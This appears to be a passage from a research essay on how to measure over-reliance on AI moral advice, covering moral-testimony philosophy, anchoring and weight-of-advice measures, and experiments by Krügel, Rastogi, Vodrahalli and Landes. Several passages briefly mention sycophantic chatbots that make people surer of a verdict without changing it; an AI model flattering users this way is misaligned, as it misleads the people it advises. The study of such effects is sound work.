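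An experiment could record how confident people are in their answer before the advice and how reliable they think the advisor is. Those who reverse their answer despite having more confidence in it than in the advisor are over-relying by their own standards. Tamura's less confident participants reversed more often, at least in the switch case, as expected if people reverse only when they trust the advisor more than themselves.

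Judging reliance by the quality of the advice gives a harsher result. If the inconsistent ChatGPT in Krügel's study was as likely to favour the wrong verdict as the right one, r was 0.5 and its verdict was no evidence. An undecided person can toss a coin to choose what to do, but the toss gives her no reason to believe that the act is right, which is what Krügel's participants had to judge. They had no way of knowing that the chatbot contradicted itself, so they may have had decent reasons for giving its advice more weight than it deserved.

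The same difficulty arises with human advisers. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, discusses Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and believes a friend who says that it is. Many equally sensible friends would have disagreed, and Eleanor would have believed the opposite if she had asked one of them. Sliwa concludes that taking someone's word is not a reliable way to form a belief about any controversial question, moral or not. The owner of a supposed Monet can't rely on one expert when equally distinguished experts call it a fake. On this view, accepting a tie-breaker may be a reasonable way to decide, but it doesn't justify the belief that the decision is right.

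Contradictory advice misses people whose answer stays the same but who become far too sure of it.

### Advice that nearly everyone judges wrong

Some moral questions have undisputed answers. Sam, another of Sliwa's characters, sees a child drowning but worries about ruining his expensive new suit, so he phones a friend for advice. The friend tells him to save the child. If a chatbot told people in Sam's position to protect the suit, almost everyone would agree the advice was wrong, and a researcher could count accepting it as over-reliance.

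A researcher could find such cases by showing many candidates to people who get no advice and keeping only those on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 3% of unadvised people approve of leaving the child, and 10% approve after a chatbot recommends it (invented figures). The advice would then have led at least 7% of people to accept a verdict that hardly anyone would defend.

Testing people on questions with obvious answers catches the worst failures but probably misses most of the common ones. Nearly everyone is sure of the answer to an obvious question and can easily dismiss bad advice about it, but people are more likely to want advice when they are unsure. Someone who would never leave a child to drown might still accept whatever a chatbot told her about a friend's expenses, so a good score on easy cases is weak evidence that people will reject bad advice on harder ones.

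Wolff's everyday dilemmas provide only a partial test of over-reliance. About a tenth of the people who had chosen the altruistic option switched after selfish advice, but not every switch should be counted as an error, because people disagree about whether it is wrong, for example, to refuse to give money to a homeless man.

Agreement is also an imperfect guide to what is right. Whole societies once accepted slavery, and anyone an adviser had persuaded to oppose it would have scored worse on this test.

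### Departing from one's own earlier verdict

A researcher who records each person's verdict before giving advice, as Tamura and Wolff did, could use that verdict as the standard instead of an agreed right answer, and count every departure from it as over-reliance.

The population experiment shows why this would be a mistake. About 40% of switches corrected a wrong answer. With the neutral message, participants gave up right answers almost as often as wrong ones (24.2% and 26.3%), so a researcher could infer almost nothing from a switch about whether the participant's first answer was right.

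First verdicts are especially poor standards when self-interest or affection may have distorted them. Sliwa gives the example of a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents for more money than the bride's. If they decide it isn't, they may have to pay the difference themselves. Another example is Susan, a schoolgirl who can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. In both cases, people ask for advice partly because they don't trust their own judgement. If Susan first thinks the pranks are harmless and an adviser changes her mind, she has received the help she wanted.

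Counting departures also misses sycophantic advice, which can make someone surer of a verdict without changing it.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people make no judgement of their own before the AI gives its recommendation. Since people tend to stick to an answer they have already given, an experimenter who asks for a first verdict may see less reliance than there would be in ordinary use.

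### Endorsing the verdict after reflection

A researcher could ask a person who accepted an AI's moral verdict to judge the question again later, once she has had time to think without the AI and has heard the case for the other side. If she then rejects the verdict, she probably gave the advice too much weight at first. Sharma and colleagues raise a similar concern about value judgements that are not authentically a person's own.

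However, further thought can make a judgement worse. Susan asks for advice because she suspects that she makes excuses for her friends. Sliwa argues that if she goes on deliberating after she gets it, the same bias may lead her to rationalise good advice away. Advice is useful in such cases because it ends deliberation. If Susan later talked herself out of good advice, the researcher would wrongly conclude that she had relied on it too much.

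Still agreeing with the advice later doesn't prove that relying on it was justified either. Krügel's participants seemed to think they would have held the advised view anyway, and many of Lyu's participants still gave changed answers two weeks after their conversations. Someone who has absorbed a chatbot's arguments will probably use them when she reflects. A person who has reported a friend also has a motive to keep believing she was right.

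A researcher could deal with part of this problem by giving different people opposite advice and measuring their views again after they reflect. Suppose the advice effect is 38 percentage points at first and still 30 points after a month of reflection (the 30-point figure is invented). For at least 30% of people, the view they held after reflection would then depend on which advice they got. Their sincere endorsement of that view wouldn't show that the advice was good, because they would have endorsed the opposite view just as sincerely after the opposite advice. If the effect fell to zero, the advice would no longer make a net difference, but the researcher still wouldn't know which view was right.

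### Is moral deference a defect in itself?

Deferring on a moral question may leave a person with a verdict that is wrong or not really her own. Some philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring even when the verdict is true. They discuss this as a problem with moral testimony, which means telling someone that an act is right or wrong. Most of their examples involve human advisers.

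*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) begins with someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But it seems odd if the friend says only that eating animals is wrong and she believes it without asking why. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony".

In Hills's view, moral testimony can give a person knowledge but not usually moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, she must grasp the reasons that make it wrong. This requires being able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to work out the verdict from the reasons, and the reasons from the verdict, including in cases that are similar but not identical.

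Suppose a colleague tells Dana to report Tom and gives no reason. She may now know that she should report him. If she understood why, she could also see that the reason doesn't apply to someone who has lost the receipts for trips he really took. People need practice to develop abilities like this, and rarely gain them just by being told the answer.

Understanding also matters for what Hills calls morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of self-interest does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Hills adds the example of a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right either.

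The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees, using the example of a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it. The patient has a good reason to take it, even though only the doctor knows why it works. Markovits argues that if the patient acts on that reason, she seems to be doing the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor responds to the evidence about the medicine, whereas the patient responds only to the doctor.

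Other pessimists explain the defect differently. According to Hills, Hopkins thinks that a person has no right to a moral belief unless she is aware of the reasons for it. Nickel and McGrath have discussed a stronger idea, that a person can't know a moral claim without access to the reasons it is true. Hills rejects this because someone can learn that a remark was unkind without knowing what made it unkind.

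McGrath also sees a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts. If there are, some people are presumably better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to experts about geography. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a less dramatic explanation. On this account, moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

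In *Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Deferring to a moral expert can therefore be admirable and is sometimes obligatory. Suppose Dana would judge cases like Tom's correctly seven times in ten and a wise colleague would do so nine times in ten. If Dana insisted on her own judgement, she would triple the risk of wronging someone.

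Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference and traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. Roughly, people are upset by the particular thing that is wrong, such as a child's fear, not by the abstract fact that something wrong has happened. Someone who has only an expert's word may know the abstract fact without having the feeling.

Sliwa denies that moral testimony has any special defect and thinks the troubling examples have other faults. Sam is at fault for needing to ask whether a child's life matters more than a suit. Since he doesn't know, he should take his friend's word, much as a colour-blind person relies on other people to identify colours. Eleanor is at fault for taking one person's word on a controversial question.

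Some people also ask for moral advice for the wrong reasons. One of Sliwa's characters consults her mother so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong. Another, Maria, has no confidence in herself and hands all her moral decisions to her husband. This would be just as troubling if she let him decide what she wore and ate. Scoring Maria's decisions one at a time could miss the problem, because every verdict she accepts might be right.

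Hills allows people to take moral advice as long as they examine it critically and accept it on its merits. Sliwa doesn't think this test separates good reliance from bad. Someone who seeks advice because of her own bias may be right not to re-examine it. Factual testimony also needs some scrutiny. For example, a patient shouldn't swallow cyanide for a headache just because a trusted doctor recommends it.

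The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Hills accepts that some people should practise making moral judgements, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She thinks deference is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. Richard Chappell, in his blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), agrees that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding. But he argues that this is no reason to disregard reliable testimony, since it doesn't show that a person who ignored the testimony would understand any more.

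Hills grants that Sliwa's explanations account for some of the unease about relying on moral testimony, but doesn't accept that they are complete. If widespread disagreement makes an adviser's judgement doubtful, it makes one's own judgement doubtful too, so it can't explain why people think it important to work out a moral question for themselves. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* questions whether testimony and understanding are so distinct, and argues that testimony can provide understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential.

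The title of Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) suggests an artificial adviser that people could use to look up moral answers as they look up facts online. Howell allows that if someone can learn a moral fact by deferring, and learning it another way would be substantially burdensome, perhaps she should almost always defer, because she may well do something impermissible if she doesn't. Howell adds that it would still have been better to gain the knowledge without deferring.

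His reason, as Hills summarises it, concerns character. A person who has only been told that she should help the needy may not feel moved to help them, and the belief may stay disconnected from her other beliefs. Hills answers that the feelings and connections could come later, and accepting a true verdict from a reliable source could be the first step.

These views lead to different ways of scoring reliance. If Enoch is right, a researcher needs to know whether the adviser is more reliable than the person who asks, and she can't measure that without knowing the right answers. If Hills is right, a person who follows right advice may still lack moral understanding. A researcher could test for some of the abilities Hills lists by asking people to explain a verdict and apply it to a new case. But on Hills's account nobody can understand why an act is wrong unless it is wrong, so a person might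 pass the test without understanding, by explaining a mistaken verdict fluently and applying it consistently.

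## Can anchoring measure reliance on a moral verdict?

A number that someone knows is random gives her no reason to change a moral judgement. If it changes her judgement anyway, she has given it too much weight, whichever moral view is right. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s. They call it anchoring, the pull of a previously seen value on a later judgement, even when the value is uninformative. If AI verdicts affect people in the same way, anchoring could be used to test for over-reliance without knowing the right answer.

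### The wheel and the anchoring index

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

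The anchoring index expresses this effect as a fraction of the distance between the two anchors:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

= (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Someone who has already made a moral judgement may likewise adjust it too little when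 she hears advice.

The index also works for moral ratings. Suppose people rate the wrongness of an act from 0 to 100, and those who first see the number 20 give an average rating of 45, while those who first see 80 give an average of 57. The index is the 12-point difference in ratings divided by the 60-point difference in anchors, or 0.2. It also works for yes-or-no verdicts if a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0. The index is then the advice effect written as a fraction, so ChatGPT's 38-point effect in Krügel's first experiment becomes 0.38.

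That is almost the same as the wheel's 0.36, but the two results don't show the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman could call their result a bias only because the wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, and participants had no reason to think it did. ChatGPT gave arguments, and the index, like the advice effect, can't separate people who found them convincing from people who deferred or anchored.

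### Weight of advice

The anchoring index compares groups. To measure how far each person moves, researchers record a first judgement, show the person some advice and let her revise. They then calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from her first judgement to the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose Dana rates how wrong it would be to keep quiet about Tom's expenses, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (as wrong as anything could be). Her first rating is 30. The chatbot rates it 80, and she revises hers to 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.4. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out that the formula treats the final judgement as a weighted average of the first judgement and the advice. Here Dana gives the chatbot a weight of 0.4 and herself a weight of 0.6, and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50.

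In most experiments people move less than Dana did. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, which means people move 20% to 30% of the way to someone else's estimate. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found somewhat higher figures in a larger and more recent summary, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

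Psychologists call this reluctance egocentric discounting and usually regard it as a mistake. If two people's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging the estimates is best because the errors partly cancel out. By that standard, people usually rely too little on advice. The argument is harder to apply to Dana's question because it assumes a true value with estimates scattered around it. A rating of 55, halfway between hers and the chatbot's, isn't obviously closer to the truth than either, and it might be a view that nobody would defend.

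Anchoring is one explanation of egocentric discounting. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people may stay too close to their own first estimate and therefore think too little about the advice. Another explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. A chatbot that explains its verdict gives people some of those missing reasons, so they might discount its advice less than a bare number.

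Moral ratings may also differ from the estimates in these experiments, which mostly concern quantities. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to a neutrally described advisor on subjective or uncertain matters than on objective ones. However, their examples of subjective matters are stock forecasts and ratings of services, and people may hold firm views about loyalty even if they are undecided about a plumber.

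### Where the measure breaks down

Weight of advice cannot be calculated when the advice equals the person's first judgement, because the formula then divides by zero. This rarely happens with random advice. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.33% of answers where it did. It could happen much more often with a sycophantic chatbot, and the measure would then miss the chatbot's influence.

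Advice that nearly equals the first judgement can also distort the measure. If Dana says 30, the chatbot says 32 and she moves to 40 for her own reasons, her weight of advice is 10/2, or 5. Researchers usually cap the value at 1, which represents following the advice completely. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the cap at 5 because people can end up more confident than their advisor.

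Different behavior can also produce the same average weight of advice. Suppose ten people start at 30 and receive advice of 80. If all ten move to 50, the average weight of advice is 0.4. If four adopt 80 and six stay at 30, the average is again 0.4, though nobody has compromised. Only the four who adopted 80 look as if they might have deferred. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend to keep their own estimate, adopt the advice or average the two, and Himmelstein and Budescu's model therefore gives each person separate probabilities of declining, adopting and compromising.

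Vodrahalli and colleagues show why the difference matters for AI. They gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and whether a person had a high income. Participants learned that their advisor was 80% accurate. They noticeably changed between 34% and 54.5% of their answers, depending on the task. The label affected how often people changed an answer, but when they did use the advice, they shifted their answers by about the same amount for either source. They used advice labelled as AI more often than advice labelled as human on paintings, cities and incomes, where most people expected an AI to do better than the average person. They used advice labelled as human more often on sarcasm, where 80% expected humans to do better.

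If the same holds for moral questions, people who doubt that an AI can judge right and wrong will mostly ignore its advice, while those who listen to it will shift their judgments as far as they would for a person. Averaging the two groups together would make it look as if everyone were mildly sceptical.

A yes-or-no verdict can't move partway toward the advice. If Dana thinks she shouldn't report Tom and the chatbot's advice is to report him, her weight of advice is 1 if she switches and 0 if she doesn't. The average across people who initially disagreed with the advice is then just the share who switched, such as the 13.1% in Wolff's experiment with ChatGPT's advice.

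Vodrahalli and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants answer on a slider, from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other. Similarly, in *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 participants rate health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), read an AI's verdict on each claim and rate it again. More than half moved towards the AI even when it told them only that the claim was likely to be true or false, though its verdict was wrong half the time. A slider for certainty would also work for a moral verdict, but it wouldn't measure how wrong someone thinks an act is, since Dana could be completely certain that keeping quiet is slightly wrong.

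Sliders don't fully solve the problem, because a chatbot rarely gives its moral verdicts as numbers. If it tells Dana only that keeping quiet is wrong, the researcher has to assign that verdict a number. Dana's move from 30 to 50 gives a weight of advice of 0.67 if the researcher counts the verdict as 60, 0.4 if it counts as 80, and 0.29 if it counts as 100. The same move can therefore make her look easily led or fairly independent, depending on the number the researcher chooses.

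A wrongness scale may also mean different things to different people. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* argues that ratings of moral wrongness are relative, just as a dog can be big for a house pet but not for a mammal. Someone thinking about office misconduct might give padded expenses an 80, while someone thinking about all the wrongs people do might give them a 5. If the chatbot's 80 is on the first scale and Dana's 30 is on the second, the 50-point gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. She might move to 50 only because she has realised how the chatbot uses the scale.

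### Is following an AI anchoring?

Researchers studying AI-assisted decisions have sometimes used a simpler measure, counting agreement with the AI as anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that use this measure. In a blog post about them, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Jason Collins objects that using informative advice is not a bias, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

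In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, together with a simple AI model's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match. But the AI was only 66.5% accurate on the data from which they drew the test cases. The researchers also reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 test cases, so the predictions that participants saw were right in 58.3% of them.

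The researchers tested whether more time would reduce anchoring by giving each worker 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case in different parts of the test. On the reversed predictions, workers disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend only just reached statistical significance. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit, which is so low that Collins suspects an error in the chart.

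Rastogi and colleagues justify their measure with a model of how people combine evidence. In a simplified version, a worker forms odds that a student will pass by multiplying two terms:

odds = (odds from the student's record) × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β.

Someone who gives the AI's prediction its proper weight has a β of 1. The researchers define anchoring bias as a β above 1, which means giving the prediction too much weight. People with a higher β agree with the AI more often, so the researchers use agreement to measure the bias.

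But whether someone agrees with the AI also depends on how accurate she thinks it is. Suppose a student's record suggests odds of 3 to 1 in favour of passing, but the AI predicts a fail. If the AI is 85% accurate, its prediction gives odds of 85 to 15 against passing, or about 5.7 to 1. The combined odds of passing are 3/5.7, or about 0.5 to 1, so she should predict a fail. If the AI is 66.5% accurate, its prediction gives odds of only about 2 to 1 against passing. The combined odds of passing are then about 1.5 to 1, so she should predict a pass.

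A worker who believed what the researchers had told her would therefore follow the AI here with a β of exactly 1. To someone who knew only the AI's real accuracy, she would look as if her β were about 2.5. (The calculation follows the model in treating the AI's prediction and the student's record as independent evidence. They overlapped, so a careful worker would have given the AI somewhat less weight.)

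Giving workers more time also doesn't show whether they anchored on the AI's answer or deferred to it. If they started from the answer and adjusted away from it, extra seconds would let them adjust further. If they deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, extra seconds would give them a better chance of finding such a reason in the student's record. As Collins points out, the experiment records only whether people disagree with the AI, and both processes can produce the same disagreements.

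The second experiment had 479 participants. The AI was about 60% accurate because it lacked three of the ten facts. One group worked without the AI. The other four had its help under different time limits, including two groups that got more time when the AI was less confident.

| Group | Correct in all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
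| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it had low confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that anchoring bias made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Collins replies that any use of the AI would have had this result. To match the unaided group on those cases, people would have had to ignore an advisor they had good reason to think was 85% accurate. The AI also made them more accurate when it was right, and since it was about as good as they were, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Collins adds that in most experiments with a better AI, people depart from its advice too often, so the usual problem is too little anchoring.

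Collins is right that agreement isn't evidence of anchoring. But some workers may still have been anchored, that is, pulled towards the AI's answer more than even an 85% record would justify, and neither experiment can show how many. The label has spread anyway. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review, repeats almost word for word the claim that AI-assisted decisions are prone to anchoring bias and that more time reduces it.

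The objection is even more serious for moral verdicts. In the student task, a researcher who told people the AI's true accuracy could at least calculate how often they should follow it. Nobody can tell Dana that a chatbot is right about loyalty 85% of the time, so there is no agreed standard for how much weight she should give its advice.

### Random numbers and punishment

To show that anchoring affects moral judgement, researchers need a number that clearly carries no moral information. The best evidence comes from law, where people turn a judgement of wrongdoing into years or money. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021). Anchors shifted decisions by a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.58) compared with control groups that saw no anchor. They found some signs that journals had favoured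 positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

Many of these anchors carried some information. A plaintiff who demands more money may have suffered more, and a prosecutor who demands a longer sentence may know the case well. But Bystranowski and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Birte Englich and colleagues in which participants set sentences closer to the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was a random number. Professional judges also took part in the series. The random demand is the legal equivalent of the wheel's number, and Collins's objection doesn't apply to it because a random number isn't useful advice.

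It is less clear whether the anchor changed anyone's moral view. The psychologists Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed the scale distortion theory, which holds that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. After seeing a high number, a judge may regard five years as a lighter sentence than before, and so choose a longer one without thinking the crime is any worse. Some research on damages fits this theory. In one study that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, a higher demand led to a higher award but didn't make the plaintiff's injuries seem more severe.

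Scale distortion probably isn't the whole explanation. If an anchor only distorts the scale briefly, thinking about another number on the same scale should undo the effect. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors, all on one scale. Their later estimate for each object still moved towards that object's anchor. However, these were estimates of physical or factual attributes, and a moral scale has fewer fixed points to keep answers steady.

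Studies of anchoring in moral dilemmas are rare. *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making* (Brand and Oaksford, 2015) tested anchors for the chance that an action would succeed. For example, 225 participants read about poisonous fumes heading for a hospital room with five patients, which an attendant could divert into a room with one. They were told that ten minutes after the accident, there would be a 50% chance that a lethal amount had already reached the five. They then learned that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed, and rated diverting the fumes from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Across five dilemmas, people rated acting as more permissible when it was more likely to work. A second experiment, which gave 70 people explicit probabilities, had a similar result.

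Despite its title, Brand and Oaksford's paper doesn't show that people anchor on irrelevant numbers. Whether an act will save anyone is morally relevant, and people were right to consider it. Brand and Oaksford also kept the anchor fixed and changed only the facts around it, and they say that the effect of varying the anchor remains to be studied. *Anchored Moral Values* (Akkaya, 2024), a master's thesis, also tests how anchoring and moral identity affect moral decisions and judgements. People who attached more importance to being moral did not judge differently from people who attached less.

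### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would give everyone the same number and change only where it came from. Participants would rate the wrongness of keeping quiet about Tom from 0 to 100. One group would see no number. A second would see 80 and know that it came from a random draw. A third would see 80 as an AI's rating, and a fourth would see 80 as another person's rating. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

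| What participants see | Average rating | Fraction of the distance from 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 40 | – |
| 80 from a random draw | 46 | 0.15 |
| 80 from an AI | 56 | 0.40 |
| 80 from a person | 58 | 0.45 |

The random number moved the average by 6 points, which is an error on any moral view. Calling the number an AI's rating moved the average another 10 points. This extra shift reflects what people think an AI's opinion is worth, so whether it is over-reliance depends on how good the AI's moral judgement is. The person's rating moved people slightly further than the AI's did, so there would be no sign of special deference to machines.

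The subtraction is only approximate. In one account of anchoring, which Bystranowski and colleagues call the selective accessibility model, people first consider whether the anchor could be right and think of reasons in its favour. They may do this less for a number they know is random than for one an AI has chosen. If so, more than 6 of the AI's 16 points would be due to anchoring. To test this, the researcher could tell some participants that the same chatbot had answered 20 to the same question in another conversation. The 80 would then be weak evidence about the act, and any effect it still had on participants' answers would seem more likely to come from anchoring than from respect for the chatbot's judgement.

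Half of each group should see the number before making a judgement, and half should see it after a first rating. Weight of advice can't be calculated without a first rating, but making one gives people an anchor of their own. In three studies on the calories in food, *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* found that people used others' opinions better when they suspended their own judgement first. Among the people who see no number, some should rate the act once and others twice. Those who rate it twice would show how much ratings drift without advice, a comparison that Tamura's study of counterarguments lacked.

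The researcher should repeat the experiment with a low number, such as 20, because with only 80 they could mistake a general tendency to give harsher ratings for anchoring. Participants should also say whether they would report Tom, and whether keeping quiet is worse than a fixed comparison, such as lying about being ill to get a day off. If the number changes the ratings but neither of these answers, it has probably changed how people use the scale rather than what they think of the act.

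The researcher can do all of this without deceiving anyone, which matters because participants who suspect a trick may discount everything they are told about the source. The researcher can collect real ratings from a chatbot and from people, choose two numbers that both the chatbot and people gave, and toss a coin to decide which one to show the random group.

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI's moral verdict with this full design. Krügel and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a moral advisor, but had no group without advice and no random verdict. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared AI and human labels on identical advice, but not on moral questions. The legal experiments used random numbers, but not AI advice. *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) tested several kinds of anchor, but on consumer ratings.

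One obstacle is the number of participants needed. Combining two numbers, three sources and two orders gives 12 groups, and the two groups that see no number bring the total to 14. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points, a researcher needs around 100 people per group, or 1,400 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference between the AI's number and the random one. Detecting the 2-point difference between the AI and the person would take about 2,500 people per group.

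## Do people follow an AI's reasons or only its answer?

If a bare "yes" from the chatbot would have changed Dana's view as much as its full answer did, she deferred to it. Researchers can test for this by removing the reasons from a piece of advice and checking whether people still follow it, or by keeping the reasons and making the advisor look unreliable. If people respond to reasons, they should follow the advice less often when the reasons are removed, and a good argument should still convince them when the advisor seems unreliable. If they defer, how reliable the advisor seems should affect them more than the argument does.

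### Advice without its argument

Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, in May 2023, tested how the argument in ChatGPT's moral advice affects people's judgments. They reused two ChatGPT answers, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Some participants read a whole answer before judging the bridge case, while others read one with the argument removed.

| Source | Argument | Endorsed pushing after advice to push | Endorsed pushing after advice not to | Advice effect |
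|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the argument didn't weaken the advice from either source. ChatGPT's advice had an effect 11 points larger without the argument, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Averaged over the two sources, advice with an argument had an effect 6 or 7 points smaller than advice without one, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. So the arguments might have added 2 or 3 points, but probably not more.

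The researchers again analysed only people who could identify both the advisor and the advice, which is one reason for caution. Of those who passed this check, 666 had read an argument and 603 had not. The difference may be chance, but if an argument helps people take in the advice, excluding those who missed it hides part of the argument's effect.

The choice of dilemma matters more. Anyone who reads the bridge case knows that pushing the man kills one person and saves five. Someone told only that it is right to push can supply the argument about numbers herself and may change her mind because of it. So if advice has the same effect with and without an argument, that doesn't prove people ignored reasons.

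### Did people justify the advice afterwards?

After giving their judgement, participants rated how plausible the advice was and how much moral authority the advisor had, both from 0 to 6. They found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one (3.95 against 3.29 for ChatGPT, 3.76 against 3.12 for the moral advisor), and they rated ChatGPT lower on authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91). Yet an argument didn't make them more likely to follow the advice, and the advisor's authority had no statistically reliable effect on whether they followed it.

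Krügel and colleagues then looked only at people who had followed the advice. Among those who had read an argument, ChatGPT's followers rated the same argument more plausible than the moral advisor's followers did (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people followed the advice first and looked for a justification afterwards. In their view, ChatGPT's followers couldn't appeal to their advisor's authority, as the moral advisor's followers could, so they persuaded themselves that the argument was good.

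To explain why people follow the advice, Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is distressing because every option is bad, and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of it. In the preprint, they call advice a "cheap" way to escape. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, says only that advice might offer an easy way out.

The ratings don't establish that followers rationalised their choice, because people who follow advice are not a random sample. Some people may follow a moral advisor out of respect but follow ChatGPT only if its argument impresses them. ChatGPT's followers would then rate the argument more highly than the advisor's followers without having rationalised anything. Among all participants who read an argument, the gap in rated plausibility between the two sources was only 0.19 points, compared with 0.52 among followers. Participants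 may also have held ChatGPT's argument to a lower standard because it came from a chatbot. Nobody measured whether participants were relieved to get the advice.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) changed the advisor in two studies and the reasons in a third. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option. UK participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

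In the first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas and then judged them. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but the attribution made no detectable difference to their judgements. The study was too small to show that the two sources were equally persuasive, since its margin of error means the attribution could have changed the effect of the advice by roughly 10 points in either direction.

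The second study provides better evidence because participants saw how good the advisor was. The researchers asked 490 people to help test a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with instructions to be either very useful or useless. Participants first judged the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, then asked the chatbot their own questions. When one person asked for help with lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Finally, everyone read one of the prepared answers to the original dilemma, presented as if AdviceAI had just written it, and judged the dilemma again.

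On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful chatbot's advice at 38 and the useless chatbot's at −33. But the useless chatbot's final advice influenced them at least as much as the useful one's.

| AdviceAI's record | Shift after selfish advice | Shift after altruistic advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 points towards selfish | 6 points towards altruistic | 24 points |
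| Useless | 18 points towards selfish | 11 points towards altruistic | 29 points |

Even allowing for chance, a good record probably added no more than 5 points to the advice effect. The shifts are larger than they would be on a typical dilemma, because the researchers chose two dilemmas where the advice had worked well in the first study.

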